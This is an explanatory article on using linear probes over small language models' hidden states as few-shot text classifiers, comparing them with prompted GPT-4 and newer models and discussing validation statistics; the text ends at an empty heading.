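# Linear probes on small language models as few-shot text classifiers, and what they show about what a model represents

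## What is a linear probe, and how does it classify text?

A linear probe is a small statistical classifier that takes as input the numbers a language model computes while processing a text. To train one, a researcher runs texts through the model, saves some of these numbers, and fits a linear formula that predicts each text's label from them. Training the probe doesn't change the language model.

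Text classification means sorting texts into a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam, or good or bad news for a company. Many people now do this by prompting a large commercial model. Probes are a cheaper alternative. In a Bank of England working paper, *Improving text classification*, Buckmann and Hill (2025) fitted probes to a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer. With a few dozen labelled examples per class, the probes often matched GPT-4, a far larger model from OpenAI. (A small model here has up to about 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.) Researchers also use the same method to find out what information a model's internal numbers contain.

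### From text to hidden states

Before a language model can process a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are words, punctuation marks or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a number. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness", numbered 359, 71 and 66291. The model then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token.

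These vectors pass through a stack of layers, which may number from 12 to 96 or more (Jurafsky and Martin, *Transformers*, 2025). Each layer first applies attention, which takes a weighted sum of information from other tokens, with more weight on the relevant ones. In a sentence that begins "The chicken didn't cross the road because it", the vector for "it" draws heavily on "chicken" and "road". A second step, the feedforward network, then transforms each token's vector separately. The layer adds the output of both steps to the existing vector, which keeps the same number of entries from layer to layer. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state, which some papers call an embedding or an activation.

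Models that generate text compute each token's hidden state using only that token and the ones before it. The hidden state of the first word in a review therefore contains nothing about the rest of the review. Only the last token's state can contain information from the whole text, so it is the natural one to use for classification.

After the final layer, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Each token has a fixed vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector and the last hidden state, which means multiplying the two number by number and adding up the products. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. To write text, a program uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it and runs the model again.

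This output step can already classify text, because many tasks can be worded as next-word prediction. Lecture slides from Stanford University (2025) show how to classify the sentiment of "I like Jackie Chan" by putting it into a string that ends where a word for its sentiment should follow, then looking at which word the model predicts. Buckmann and Hill compare only the logits of the allowed answers, such as "Yes" and "No", and record the answer with the higher logit, which is the model's next-token answer. The fixed vector for "Yes" gives a direction in the space of hidden states, called the label-token direction for "Yes". The model answers "Yes" when the hidden state scores higher along that direction than along the one for "No".

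### The formula

A probe keeps the hidden state and replaces those fixed directions with one learned from labelled examples. The usual method is logistic regression, a statistical technique much older than language models. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain it in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification* with a short film review and six features that a person might choose by hand. Each feature has a weight, which is positive if the feature is evidence that the review is favourable and negative if it is evidence against that.

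| Feature of the review | Value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of positive words | 3 | 2.5 | 7.50 |
| Number of negative words | 2 | −5.0 | −10.00 |
| Contains "no" | 1 | −1.2 | −1.20 |
| Number of first- and second-person pronouns | 3 | 0.5 | 1.50 |
| Contains "!" | 0 | 2.0 | 0.00 |
| Logarithm of the length | 4.19 | 0.7 | 2.93 |

The products sum to 0.73. Adding the intercept, a constant of 0.1, gives 0.83, and an S-shaped function converts that score to a probability of 0.70 that the review is favourable. The probe classifies a review as favourable if this probability is above 0.5.

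In a linear probe the hidden state takes the place of the hand-made features. Write *h* for the hidden state, *a* for the list of weights (one for each number in *h*) and *a*₀ for the intercept. For two classes, the probability that a text belongs to the first class is

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a*₀ + *a*·*h*)))

where *a*·*h* is the dot product. The expression *a*₀ + *a*·*h* equals the log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Where it is zero, the probe is undecided at *p* = 0.5, and the points with that value form a flat surface that cuts the space of hidden states in two. The weights *a* point at right angles to that surface. This flatness is what makes the probe linear: it cannot bend the boundary around awkward cases, and it succeeds only if the language model has already placed the two classes on more or less opposite sides.

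Training means finding the weights that make the known labels as probable as possible. With *y* = 1 for texts in the first class and *y* = 0 for the others, the computer minimises

−Σ [*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)] + λ‖*a*‖²

where the sum runs over the labelled examples. The part with the sum is the negative log-likelihood. For a text with *y* = 1, it adds 0.11 to the total if the probe gives *p* = 0.9, and 2.30 if the probe gives *p* = 0.1, so confident mistakes are expensive. Buckmann and Hill print the formula without the leading minus sign. That must be a slip, since minimising the printed version would drive the probe towards wrong labels. The usual aim, as O'Connor (2024), in *Text Classification*, puts it in a set of lecture slides, is to maximise the likelihood of the training data, and minimising its negative logarithm comes to the same thing.

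The last term is the ridge penalty. It is the sum of the squared weights multiplied by λ, a number that the researcher chooses before training. A large λ forces the weights towards zero and makes every prediction nearly the same. A hidden state has thousands of entries, so with only a few dozen examples, some set of weights almost always separates the training texts perfectly. If λ is zero, the computer can then keep lowering the loss forever by making those weights larger. A small penalty prevents this. Buckmann and Hill's software tries a sequence of 100 values of λ, and they use the smallest. They call the method penalised logistic regression, or PLR-E when it runs on the hidden state (the E is for embedding). Their variant PLR-L uses only the logits of the answer tokens, which are two to four numbers per text instead of thousands.

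### Checking that it works

A probe that fits its training examples perfectly may have learned quirks of those examples that do not apply to other texts, which is called overfitting. To check for this, researchers test the probe on labelled texts that were kept out of training. Buckmann and Hill set aside 20% of each dataset as test data and drew training samples of various sizes from the other 80%. They repeated the procedure 50 times because, with so few training examples, the result can depend a good deal on which ones are drawn.

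The most common score is accuracy, the share of test texts that get the right label. Accuracy can be misleadingly high when one class is rare. If 10 of 100 messages are spam, a classifier that never flags anything is 90% accurate but useless. The F1 score guards against this by combining precision, the share of flagged messages that are spam, with recall, the share of spam that the classifier flags. Lecture slides by Hockenmaier give the formula as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If a classifier flags eight of the 100 messages and six of them are spam, its precision is 0.75, its recall 0.60 and its F1 score 0.67, even though its accuracy is 94%. With several classes, researchers often average the F1 scores of all classes to get the macro F1 score. Buckmann and Hill report both accuracy and F1, and they balanced their two-class datasets so that blind guessing scores about 50%.

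### The recipe, on one sentence

One of the 17 datasets in Buckmann and Hill contains sentences from financial news, each labelled positive, negative or neutral. In one sentence, the speaker is "extremely delighted with this project and the continuation of cooperation with Viking Line".

The first step is to wrap the sentence in a task prompt, a few words that state the classification task. Here the prompt puts "The following sentence contains financial news:" before the sentence, and "Does the sentence have (a) positive, (b) negative, (c) neutral sentiment?" followed by "Answer: (" after it. The prompt ends at an open bracket so that the likely next token is a letter. The hidden state at that point should then contain whatever the model has computed about which letter fits.

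Next, a program runs the model once on the whole prompt, without generating any text, and saves the last token's hidden state from the final layer, just before the output step. (Earlier layers can also be used, and sometimes work better.) For Llama 2 7B, the seven-billion-parameter model from Meta that Buckmann and Hill use as their baseline, this state is a list of 4,096 numbers. The program does the same for every labelled sentence, always with the same task prompt. Sixty labelled sentences give a table with 60 rows and 4,096 columns, plus a column of labels. The remaining work is ordinary statistics that any standard package can do.

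This task has three classes, so the probe extends the formula above by giving each class its own weights and intercept. It computes a score for each class and turns the three scores into probabilities with softmax, as the language model's output step does for its whole vocabulary.

To classify a new sentence, the program wraps it in the same task prompt, runs the model once, and feeds the last hidden state to the probe. For example, another sentence from the same dataset reports that net sales fell by 5% from the previous accounting period. If the probe's three scores were 0.2 for positive, 2.1 for negative and 0.9 for neutral, softmax would convert them to probabilities of 10%, 69% and 21%, and the probe would label the sentence negative.

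### What changes and what does not

For two classes, this recipe trains 4,097 numbers (4,096 weights and one intercept). For the three classes of the financial news, it trains three times as many, 12,291. The language model's roughly seven billion parameters stay fixed. This is the main difference from fine-tuning, which changes those parameters and takes more time, computing power and expertise. The recipe also differs from in-context learning, in which the user puts labelled examples into the prompt and trains nothing.

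The language model still has to run once for every text, and this takes nearly all the computing. Buckmann and Hill acknowledge that a model with several billion parameters is much slower at this step than older text classifiers with fewer than a billion. They used a compressed copy of the model, which stores each parameter in about four bits, so that it could run on a consumer machine with 16 gigabytes of memory and no graphics processor.

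A linear probe needs access to the model's hidden states. A user who downloads an open model can save any number that it computes. A user of a commercial model normally sends text to the company's servers and gets text back, and can see little of the computation in between. *Prompt-Augmented Linear Probing* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes this limited access as the usual arrangement for large models. Some companies do sell vectors for texts, and Buckmann and Hill tried such a service from OpenAI, but those vectors come from a separate embedding model rather than from GPT-4's hidden states. Running the model locally has other benefits that matter to a central bank. Confidential documents stay in-house, there is no charge per text, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model. This last benefit matters more for a probe than for a prompt, because the probe's weights are fitted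 to the hidden states of one particular model and may no longer work after an update.

### Where probes come from

Researchers developed probing mainly to study models, not to build better text classifiers. Belinkov (2021), in the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, traces the idea to two 2015 papers that trained classifiers on word vectors to see which grammatical and semantic properties they could predict. In 2016, another group probed the hidden states of a translation system to see how much syntax it had learned without explicit teaching.

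The word "probe" for these classifiers goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), a paper on image recognition. Alain and Bengio fitted a separate linear classifier to the output of each layer and compared these probes to thermometers that take readings at many points in a machine without affecting it. In the image model ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% on the raw pixels to 31% near the output.

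That result reflects an improvement in the form of the information from layer to layer. A layer cannot add information about a picture, because it computes its output from the layer below. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between form and content by printing the raw code of an image file next to the picture itself, which shows a lion. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only in the picture. A linear probe measures how far a model has brought a property into a form that a simple formula can pick out, which is a narrower question than whether the information is there at all.

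Cho and colleagues later put probes to practical use. They wanted to adapt a language model without changing its parameters, and they saw that in-context learning stops improving once the prompt is full. A probe doesn't have this limit because its examples don't have to fit into one prompt. They trained logistic regression and four other simple classifiers on the states of GPT-J, an open model, after putting each text in a short template that turned "very interesting." into "Review: very interesting. Sentiment:". Two years later, Buckmann and Hill (2024) published the first version of the Bank of England work, *Logistic Regression makes small LLMs strong and explainable "tens-of-shot" classifiers*. They applied much the same method to compressed models on ordinary hardware and compared the results with GPT-4's.

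### Classifying and understanding

A probe used as a classifier only needs to label new texts correctly. Relying partly on exclamation marks is a risk to watch, but it doesn't make the labels any less correct. Any method that raises test accuracy is welcome, including a task prompt that steers the model towards the right question.

Using a probe to understand the model is harder, because accuracy depends on the probe and its training data as well as the model, as Belinkov stresses. Alain and Bengio attached probes to a small network for recognising handwritten digits before training the network, when its parameters were still random. The probes' error still fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. That is a respectable result for a digit classifier, but it is no evidence of what the network had learned, since the network had not yet been trained.

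For this reason, studies of the second kind rely on comparisons. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a probing experiment as a combination of a task, a model and a probe. It recommends changing only the model or only the probe between two experiments, so that a difference in accuracy has one possible source. Small differences take a lot of data to confirm. The datasets in common probing collections range from hundreds of examples to more than 100,000, whereas a practical classifier may need only a few dozen. The task prompt also complicates these studies, because a hidden state that follows a question about sentiment reflects what the model computes when the prompt raises the subject. The same sentence without the question may produce a different hidden state.

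A property is decodable if a probe can predict it from the hidden states of texts the probe was not trained on. The model uses the property if changing it inside the model changes the output in the expected way. Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on interpretability methods illustrates the difference with the sentence "This movie was terrible". A probe on the eighth layer of a model labels the sentence negative with 98% confidence, so the sentiment can be read from that layer. But the probe cannot show whether the model relies on the sentiment when it produces its next word. To find out, a researcher has to alter the hidden state and see whether the output changes.

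## Can a small model with a probe match a prompted large model?

A small model with a probe can match a prompted large model on average, given about 100 labelled examples. Buckmann and Hill compared a probe on Llama 2 7B with GPT-4 on 17 tasks. At 100 examples, the probe's mean accuracy was 80% and GPT-4's was 77%. GPT-4 was still slightly ahead on most tasks at that point, but it did badly on a few, which pulled its mean below the probe's.

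### The comparison

Ten of the 17 tasks have two classes, six have three and one has four. The texts are tweets, news headlines, YouTube comments, sentences from film reviews and financial news, legal questions from members of the public, and statements by the US Federal Reserve committee that sets interest rates. Some tasks concern tone, such as whether a tweet is ironic, and others concern content, such as whether a legal question involves a crime or whether a headline about gold describes the past or the future.

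Buckmann and Hill used the method described above with the four-bit copy of Llama 2 7B, and averaged each accuracy over the 50 random draws. They prompted GPT-4 zero-shot, stating the task but giving no labelled examples. They ran the experiments in late 2023, when GPT-4 was the standard model to compare against.

With 10 labelled examples in total, the probe's mean accuracy was 69%. It rose to 75% with 30 examples, 80% with 100, 82% with 250 and 83% with 400. Llama 2's own next-token answer, which uses no labels, averaged 62%. The probe with 10 examples was more accurate than that answer in nine of the 17 tasks.

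The table orders the tasks by the probe's lead over GPT-4 at 100 labels. The last column gives the smallest training set, in labels per class, at which the probe's average accuracy passed GPT-4's.

| Task | Classes | Llama 2's own answer | Probe, 100 labels | Probe, 400 labels | GPT-4 | Labels per class to pass GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance on atheism | 3 | 24% | 77% | 82% | 47% | 1 |
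| Clickbait | 2 | 68% | 97% | 99% | 72% | 2 |
| Gold headlines | 2 | 77% | 87% | 88% | 73% | 5 |
| Irony | 2 | 66% | 82% | 86% | 73% | 10 |
| Stance on abortion | 3 | 63% | 71% | 75% | 67% | 20 |
| Legal: money | 2 | 70% | 80% | 83% | 77% | 25 |
| Hate speech | 2 | 67% | 68% | 72% | 69% | 62 |
| Financial news | 3 | 31% | 81% | 84% | 82% | 67 |
| Legal: work | 2 | 88% | 94% | 95% | 95% | 250 |
| Weather tweets | 3 | 52% | 82% | 84% | 84% | 67 |
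| Spam | 2 | 67% | 90% | 93% | 92% | 125 |
| Film reviews | 2 | 89% | 90% | 91% | 92% | never |
| Emotions | 4 | 49% | 76% | 79% | 79% | 100 |
| Offensive tweets | 2 | 60% | 67% | 72% | 70% | 125 |
| Legal: crime | 2 | 83% | 83% | 85% | 90% | never |
| Stance on feminism | 3 | 57% | 68% | 72% | 75% | never |
| Central banking | 3 | 43% | 58% | 63% | 67% | never |
| **Mean** | | 62% | 80% | 83% | 77% | |

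Detecting clickbait, headlines written to lure readers into clicking, is one of the probe's clearest successes. The probe outperforms GPT-4 with two examples per class and makes almost no mistakes with 400 labels.

On film reviews, the probe comes close to GPT-4's accuracy but never exceeds it. Llama 2's own answers are already right 89% of the time on these reviews, so a probe has little room to improve on them.

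The probe falls furthest short of GPT-4 on the central banking task, where it gains only five points between 100 and 400 labels and ends four points behind. The task is to classify statements as hawkish (leaning towards higher interest rates), dovish (leaning towards lower ones) or neutral. Annotators labelled the statements using a detailed guide that defined hawkish and dovish separately for eight topics, such as energy prices and the money supply. Buckmann and Hill describe this task as more complex than the others. A few hundred examples may not be enough for a linear probe to learn such rules.

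### A few large wins

With 100 labels, the probe beats GPT-4 by about three points on average across the 17 tasks, though it wins only six of them. Eight of its eleven losses are by three points or less, and the largest, on central banking, is by nine. Its largest wins are by 30 points on atheism, 25 on clickbait and 14 on the gold headlines. Without atheism and clickbait, GPT-4 would be ahead by about half a point on average.

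Buckmann and Hill also report medians of 81% for the probe and 75% for GPT-4. These hide the same pattern, because the two medians come from different tasks. The median of the per-task differences is one point in GPT-4's favour.

The size of the probe's lead therefore depends a good deal on why GPT-4 did so badly on two tasks. Detecting clickbait is not especially hard. *Stop Clickbait* (Chakraborty, Paranjape and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the dataset, reported 93% accuracy years before models like GPT-4 existed. Its test texts were not the 800 headlines that Buckmann and Hill sampled, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but GPT-4's 72% is clearly low. A likely reason is that the dataset uses its own criteria for clickbait, which a classifier can learn from the labels but a model given only a short question has to guess.

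The atheism task shows more directly how this can happen. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) pairs each tweet with a target that the tweet may not mention. The labelling rules from SemEval, the competition that used the data, count a tweet as against a target if its writer supports something opposed to that target. A tweet praising God therefore counts as against atheism, although "neutral" would be a reasonable answer if the question came without the rule. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same rules cover the tweets about feminism, where GPT-4 reaches 75% and the probe never matches it.

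A probe's ability to learn the labellers' conventions is an advantage for someone who needs texts sorted in a particular way, but it isn't evidence that the small model processes the texts better than GPT-4 does. Buckmann and Hill tested GPT-4 only zero-shot, and it might also have gained a lot from a prompt that explained the conventions or included a few examples.

Buckmann and Hill also scored every method by macro F1, which gives each class equal weight. The overall results are similar, with means at 100 labels of 0.78 for the probe and 0.76 for GPT-4, and the count is again six tasks to eleven. However, the probe looks weaker on the tasks with three or four classes, which they did not balance. Its deficit on feminism grows from 7 points to 11, its lead on atheism shrinks from 30 to 20, and its small lead on abortion becomes a small deficit. This suggests that the probe does worse on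 the rarer classes, which have few examples in a random sample of 100 texts.

### How many labels it takes to win most tasks

Buckmann and Hill state that 60 to 75 labels per class are enough for the probe to beat GPT-4 in the majority of datasets. This doesn't contradict the count of six wins out of 17, which is based on 100 labels in total. That total works out to 50 labels per class in a two-class task, 33 in a three-class task and 25 in the four-class one.

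The last column of the table shows that six tasks need 25 labels per class or fewer, hate speech needs 62, and financial news and weather tweets each need 67. Together these are nine of the 17 tasks, a majority. For a three-class task, 67 per class means about 200 labels in total. The 2024 version of the paper puts the threshold for a lead in over half the tasks at more than 75 labels per class.

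The majority is narrow. On weather tweets, the probe and GPT-4 both round to 84% at 250 and 400 labels, so any win there is by less than a percentage point. At 400 labels in total, the probe leads in ten tasks, ties in three to the nearest point and trails in four.

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) found a similar average with a different method. In *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification*, they fine-tuned small models on eight tasks and measured how many labels the small models needed to overtake larger models that were only prompted. The average was about 100, but the number varied widely by task. On four tasks with four or more classes, 30 to 40 labels were enough to overtake the best zero-shot model. Three of the two-class tasks took 350, and a question-answering task took 4,250.

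These results are averages, and a particular training set can do worse. Pecher and colleagues therefore also looked for a safer threshold, the number of labels at which the small model's mean minus one standard deviation exceeds the large model's mean plus one standard deviation. On a two-class sentiment task, this raised the requirement from 350 labels to 900. A user with only one set of labels should probably plan for closer to 900.

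### The validation argument

A zero-shot prompt needs no labelled texts to classify with, but Buckmann and Hill argue that checking whether the prompted model works takes roughly as many labelled texts as training a probe.

A model's general reputation is a poor guide to its accuracy on a new task. GPT-4's accuracy across these 17 tasks ranges from 47% to 95%, and few people would have guessed which task would be worst. The only way to find out how accurate a model is on a new task is to label some texts by hand and compare its answers with those labels.

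Skipping this check can change a study's conclusions. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 language models label the texts for 37 tasks from published social-science studies, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. With labels from the best models, about 31% of the tests led to a different conclusion than human labels did. With labels from the smallest models, half did. Wording the prompts carefully barely helped. Yet of 85 papers that recommended labelling by language model, 48 disregarded validation altogether.

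Suppose a user labels 100 texts to check GPT-4's accuracy, and GPT-4 gets 75 of them right. The 95% confidence interval around that 75% is 18 points wide, from about 65% to 83%. It would be 36 points wide with 25 labels, 25 points with 50, and still 11 points with 250. Buckmann and Hill computed these widths with the Wilson score method, which works well in small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) compared this method with the more common textbook formula on simulated data. At 100 test items, the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, while the Wilson intervals contained it close to 95% of the time.

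A user who needs a reasonably precise figure for GPT-4 will therefore have 100 or more labelled texts, about as many as a probe needs for training. The same texts can also test the probe, through cross-validation. With 100 texts, the user splits them into 20 groups of five, trains a probe on 95 texts and tests it on the other five, and repeats this until every group has been the test set once. This uses every text for both training and testing, but never tests a probe on texts it was trained on.

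Finally, Buckmann and Hill tested whether a user could tell from the same labels that GPT-4 is the better classifier. If not, the user has no statistical ground for preferring it and can choose the probe for its advantages in cost and privacy. They drew 250 random samples from each dataset at each sample size, up to 400 labels. In each sample, they measured GPT-4's accuracy on all the texts and the probe's by cross-validation. They declared a winner when the middle 90% of the 250 differences in accuracy all lay on the same side of zero.

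At the smallest sample sizes, GPT-4 was usually better on average, but results varied so much between samples that it was not the statistical winner on any task. Larger samples reduced this variation, but GPT-4's lead also shrank. GPT-4 was the statistical winner at some sample size on three of the 17 tasks, and the probe was the winner on seven by the largest sample size. At least seven tasks had no winner even at 400 labels.

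A rough calculation shows why so many tasks stay undecided. When two classifiers label the same texts, the difference in their accuracy depends only on the texts that exactly one of them gets right. Bowyer and colleagues explain that using the same texts makes the comparison more precise, because texts that are hard for both cancel out. Even so, if exactly one of the two is right on 20% of texts and the observed difference in accuracy is three points, it takes about 850 labelled texts for a 95% interval around that difference to exclude zero. The probe's accuracy stops rising quickly well before it has that many labels.

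In Buckmann and Hill's results, GPT-4 is statistically better than the probe on three tasks, and at 400 labels its average accuracy is still higher on four. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that the probe equals or beats GPT-4 on all but one dataset once there are enough labels to tell which is better.

### Where the argument fails

The argument is strongest for a user who needs a precise accuracy figure and weaker for one who needs less certainty. Buckmann and Hill accept that for a quick one-off analysis, GPT-4 will usually be accurate enough and less work. Some checks also need very few labels. By their calculation, getting eight of ten texts right is enough to show that a two-class classifier does better than guessing. GPT-4 would normally pass that test on YouTube spam, where its accuracy is 92%, compared with an average of 69% for a probe trained on ten labelled comments.

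A second problem is that a test can miss a real difference. On central banking, GPT-4 leads by nine points at 100 labels, which matters to anyone using the output but can easily be lost in the noise of a single sample. The user may also have evidence beyond the 100 labels. If published results show GPT-4 ahead on similar tasks, the user can reasonably rely on them to decide. The argument shows that the probe is an acceptable choice when the test is inconclusive, but not that it is the better one.

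Cross-validation also makes uncertainty harder to estimate. It uses each text for both training and testing, so the errors in different groups are related, and the usual formula for the uncertainty ignores this. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, simulated a case similar to a probe: a penalised logistic regression with 90 examples and 1,000 features. Intervals that should have missed the true error rate 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to be reliable. The simulated features were independent of one another, unlike the entries of a hidden state, so the figure for a real probe may differ. Bates and colleagues also found that cross-validation is better at estimating a method's average performance over many training sets than the performance of the one classifier a user has just trained.

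Buckmann and Hill avoid the faulty formula by measuring the variation across 250 samples directly. They acknowledge that a user with one set of labels can't do this, calling the extra variance from training "not estimable". Their samples also come from limited pools. The smallest dataset has 639 texts, so any two samples of 400 overlap heavily, and the results probably vary less than they would with 400 new texts each time. Some of the statistically significant wins, for either side, might not hold on new data. Keeping some labelled texts purely for testing would be cleaner, but the probe would have fewer to learn from, and the claim that it needs no extra labels would no longer quite hold.

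Rare classes are harder still. If one message in 100 is spam, a random sample of 100 contains one example on average, which is not enough to train a probe. Buckmann and Hill did not test this situation. They balanced the two-class datasets and, in the resampling test, rejected any sample with fewer than two texts from each class. A prompted model is also hard to validate here, but it can start sorting messages, and its guesses can help a person find more examples to label.

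Perhaps the most serious objection is that the labels could improve GPT-4 too. A user who has 100 labelled texts can put some of them into the prompt, or use them to choose between several prompts. The validation argument counts the labels' benefit to the probe but not to GPT-4. On a two-class sentiment task, Pecher and colleagues found that fine-tuned models needed about 350 labels to overtake the best zero-shot model, but 9,000 to overtake the best model with examples in its prompt. On most of their other tasks the difference was far smaller, and on a task with 14 topics the number of labels needed only rose from 40 to 50. So the objection can be decisive or trivial, depending on the task, and Buckmann and Hill's results for GPT-4 can't show how much it matters for their tasks.

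If the aim is to test a hypothesis about a collection of texts rather than to label every one, 100 human labels can be analysed directly, without either classifier. Baumann and colleagues found that this gave false positives about 10% of the time, and that combining human labels with a language model's, without a statistical correction, raised the rate to between 30% and 40%. They studied labels from prompted models, but a probe's labels also contain errors, which could distort a result even if the probe is highly accurate.

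Even so, a probe is worth trying in one common kind of project, where an organisation wants to sort thousands of similar texts for years and has to show that the sorting works. The organisation will need a few hundred labels whichever method it uses. Training a probe on them takes little extra effort, and comparing the probe with GPT-4 then takes almost none.

### Larger, smaller and more compressed models

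The probe would be of limited use if it worked well with only one model. Buckmann and Hill repeated the comparison with Llama 2 13B, which has almost twice as many parameters, and with StableLM Zephyr 3B, a smaller but newer model from Stability AI.

| Model | Mean accuracy of its own next-token answer | Mean accuracy of a probe with 100 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 66% | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B | 62% | 80% |
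| StableLM Zephyr 3B | 63% | 79% |

Probes on the 3B, 7B and 13B models have nearly the same average accuracy, and they are also close within most tasks. On financial news, the probes are right 82%, 81% and 82% of the time, while the models' own answers are right 66%, 31% and 63% of the time. Across all 17 tasks, the gap between the best and worst of the three models averages about 16 points for their own answers and 4 points for the probes.

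Irony and hate speech are exceptions. On irony, the probe on the 3B model scores only 66%, against 82% for the 7B model. On hate speech, the 3B model's probe scores highest, with 72%, followed by 68% for the 7B model and 61% for the 13B model. It therefore makes sense to try more than one model on a particular task. These results can't isolate the effect of the number of parameters, because the 13B model was tuned for chat and the 3B model has a different developer and training history.

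Buckmann and Hill's probes did worse on two embedding models, which turn text into vectors but do not generate text, than on any of the three generative models. With the same 100 labels, the probes averaged 75% on OpenAI's embedding model and 73% on an open one called bge, both slightly behind GPT-4.

Compression, also called quantisation, had a similar effect to changing the model. Rounding every parameter to four bits shrinks Llama 2 7B to about 3.5 gigabytes. Buckmann and Hill compared this four-bit copy with copies at two and eight bits. On most tasks, the model's own answers were substantially more accurate at eight bits and less accurate at two. The probe's accuracy changed much less, particularly with larger training sets.

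Pecher and colleagues found that four-bit compression made a negligible difference even to prompted models. They used other models, so the two findings need not conflict, but how much compression damages a model's own answers evidently varies. Four-bit compression seems a sensible choice for a probe on Llama 2, because the eight-bit version takes twice the memory and about 30% longer to generate each token, but improves the probe only a little.

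## Does the result hold for other tasks and newer models?

Probes on small models have also beaten some newer large models, but there is less evidence for this than for the GPT-4 result. The closest recent comparison covers two patent datasets and used well over 1,000 labels for each. Buckmann and Hill tested GPT-4 in late 2023, and no comparison with the strongest models of late 2026 seems to have appeared. Those models may do much better on the same 17 tasks, so we can't assume the GPT-4 result holds for them.

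### Patents and newer large models

*Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2025) compares prompted models with several kinds of trained classifier on two patent datasets. In the first, each patent belongs to one of five categories of data storage and networking, while in the second, a patent can belong to several of 14 categories. A 2026 revision includes Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

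The method closest to Buckmann and Hill's probe is a linear classifier on vectors from LLM2Vec, a version of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had adapted to turn texts into vectors. Training the classifier did not change LLM2Vec's parameters. The scores below are micro F1, which pools the decisions for all categories. On the five-category dataset, it equals accuracy.

| Method | Five categories | 14 categories |
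|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on the fixed 8B model | 0.865 | 0.833 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, five examples in the prompt | 0.823 | 0.752 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no examples | 0.785 | 0.694 |
| GPT-5.4, five examples in the prompt | 0.807 | 0.652 |
| GPT-5.4, no examples | 0.797 | 0.642 |

The linear classifier scores highest on both datasets, but it was trained on 1,481 patents for the first and 1,731 for the second, so this is not a few-shot result. Its scores are also the best of four training runs. On the five-category dataset, its lead over Claude is 17 of the 400 test patents, which could partly be luck. The eight-point lead on the other dataset is more convincing.

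As in the older study, fuller prompts might have narrowed the gap. The prompts named the categories without defining them, and five examples can't do much to explain 14 categories.

Prompted models can even be less accurate than logistic regression on simple word counts. *Op-Fed* (2025) is a collection of labelled sentences from the Federal Reserve's interest-rate meetings. Two of its tasks ask whether a reader needs the surrounding text to label a sentence. On both tasks, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were less accurate than this regression and than always giving the more common answer. Presumably the models' labels reflected a different standard from the annotators' for when a sentence needs context.

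Small models have also improved. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2026) reports about 75% accuracy for Qwen 3.5 9B, an open model, without labelled examples. Llama 2 7B averaged 62% on Buckmann and Hill's tasks. The tasks differ, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure progress, but a probe can add less when a small model already answers well.

### Predicting a large model's scores

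Probes can also grade text. In *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose Representation-as-a-Judge, a method in which a probe on a small model predicts the score a large model would give an answer. They had Llama 3 8B answer questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and GPQA (advanced science). DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five aspects: consistency with the question, logic, informativeness, fluency and factual accuracy.

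Next, they gave the same grading prompts to four small models and trained probes on the hidden states to predict DeepSeek's scores. They kept equal numbers of answers for each score, which left 68 to 568 training answers, depending on the collection and aspect. Some probes predicted the exact score, and others predicted only whether it was high (4 or 5) or low. This table gives the mean F1 score (%) over the 15 combinations of collection and aspect.

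| Small model | High or low: prompted | High or low: probe | Exact score: prompted | Exact score: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 52 | 78 | 18 | 52 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 46 | 78 | 13 | 49 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52 | 81 | 18 | 53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58 | 78 | 23 | 51 |

Three fifths of the answers have a low score, so labeling every answer low would give an F1 score of 45 on the easier task. Prompting Llama 3.2 1B does no better. The probes score 20 to 32 points higher than prompting, and their scores hardly depend on the size of the small model.

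Some of that gap comes from how Li and colleagues prompted the small models. They had each model write out its score with some randomness, whereas Buckmann and Hill compared the logits of the allowed answers. The individual results are also noisy, since the smallest test set had only 17 answers. But the probes did better in nearly every combination, so noise can't explain the overall pattern. *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026) reports a similar gap for computer code. Probes detected security flaws with 72% to 77% accuracy, while the same models' yes-or-no answers were right about half the time.

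Li and colleagues treated scores from another model, DeepSeek, as correct, so a probe's F1 score measures how closely it agrees with DeepSeek, including where DeepSeek is wrong. They also used the probe's scores to select training data for Llama 2 7B, which performed about as well as it did when DeepSeek selected the data, and better than with a random selection.

The probes did badly when they were tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. Li and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3 1.7B with answers from GSM8K and tested them on MATH, and the other way round. On the high-or-low task, the mean F1 score fell from about 80 to 46, roughly what a probe would get by calling every answer low. Li and colleagues call these scores comparable to the original ones, which is inconsistent with their own figures.

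### A probe on Gemini

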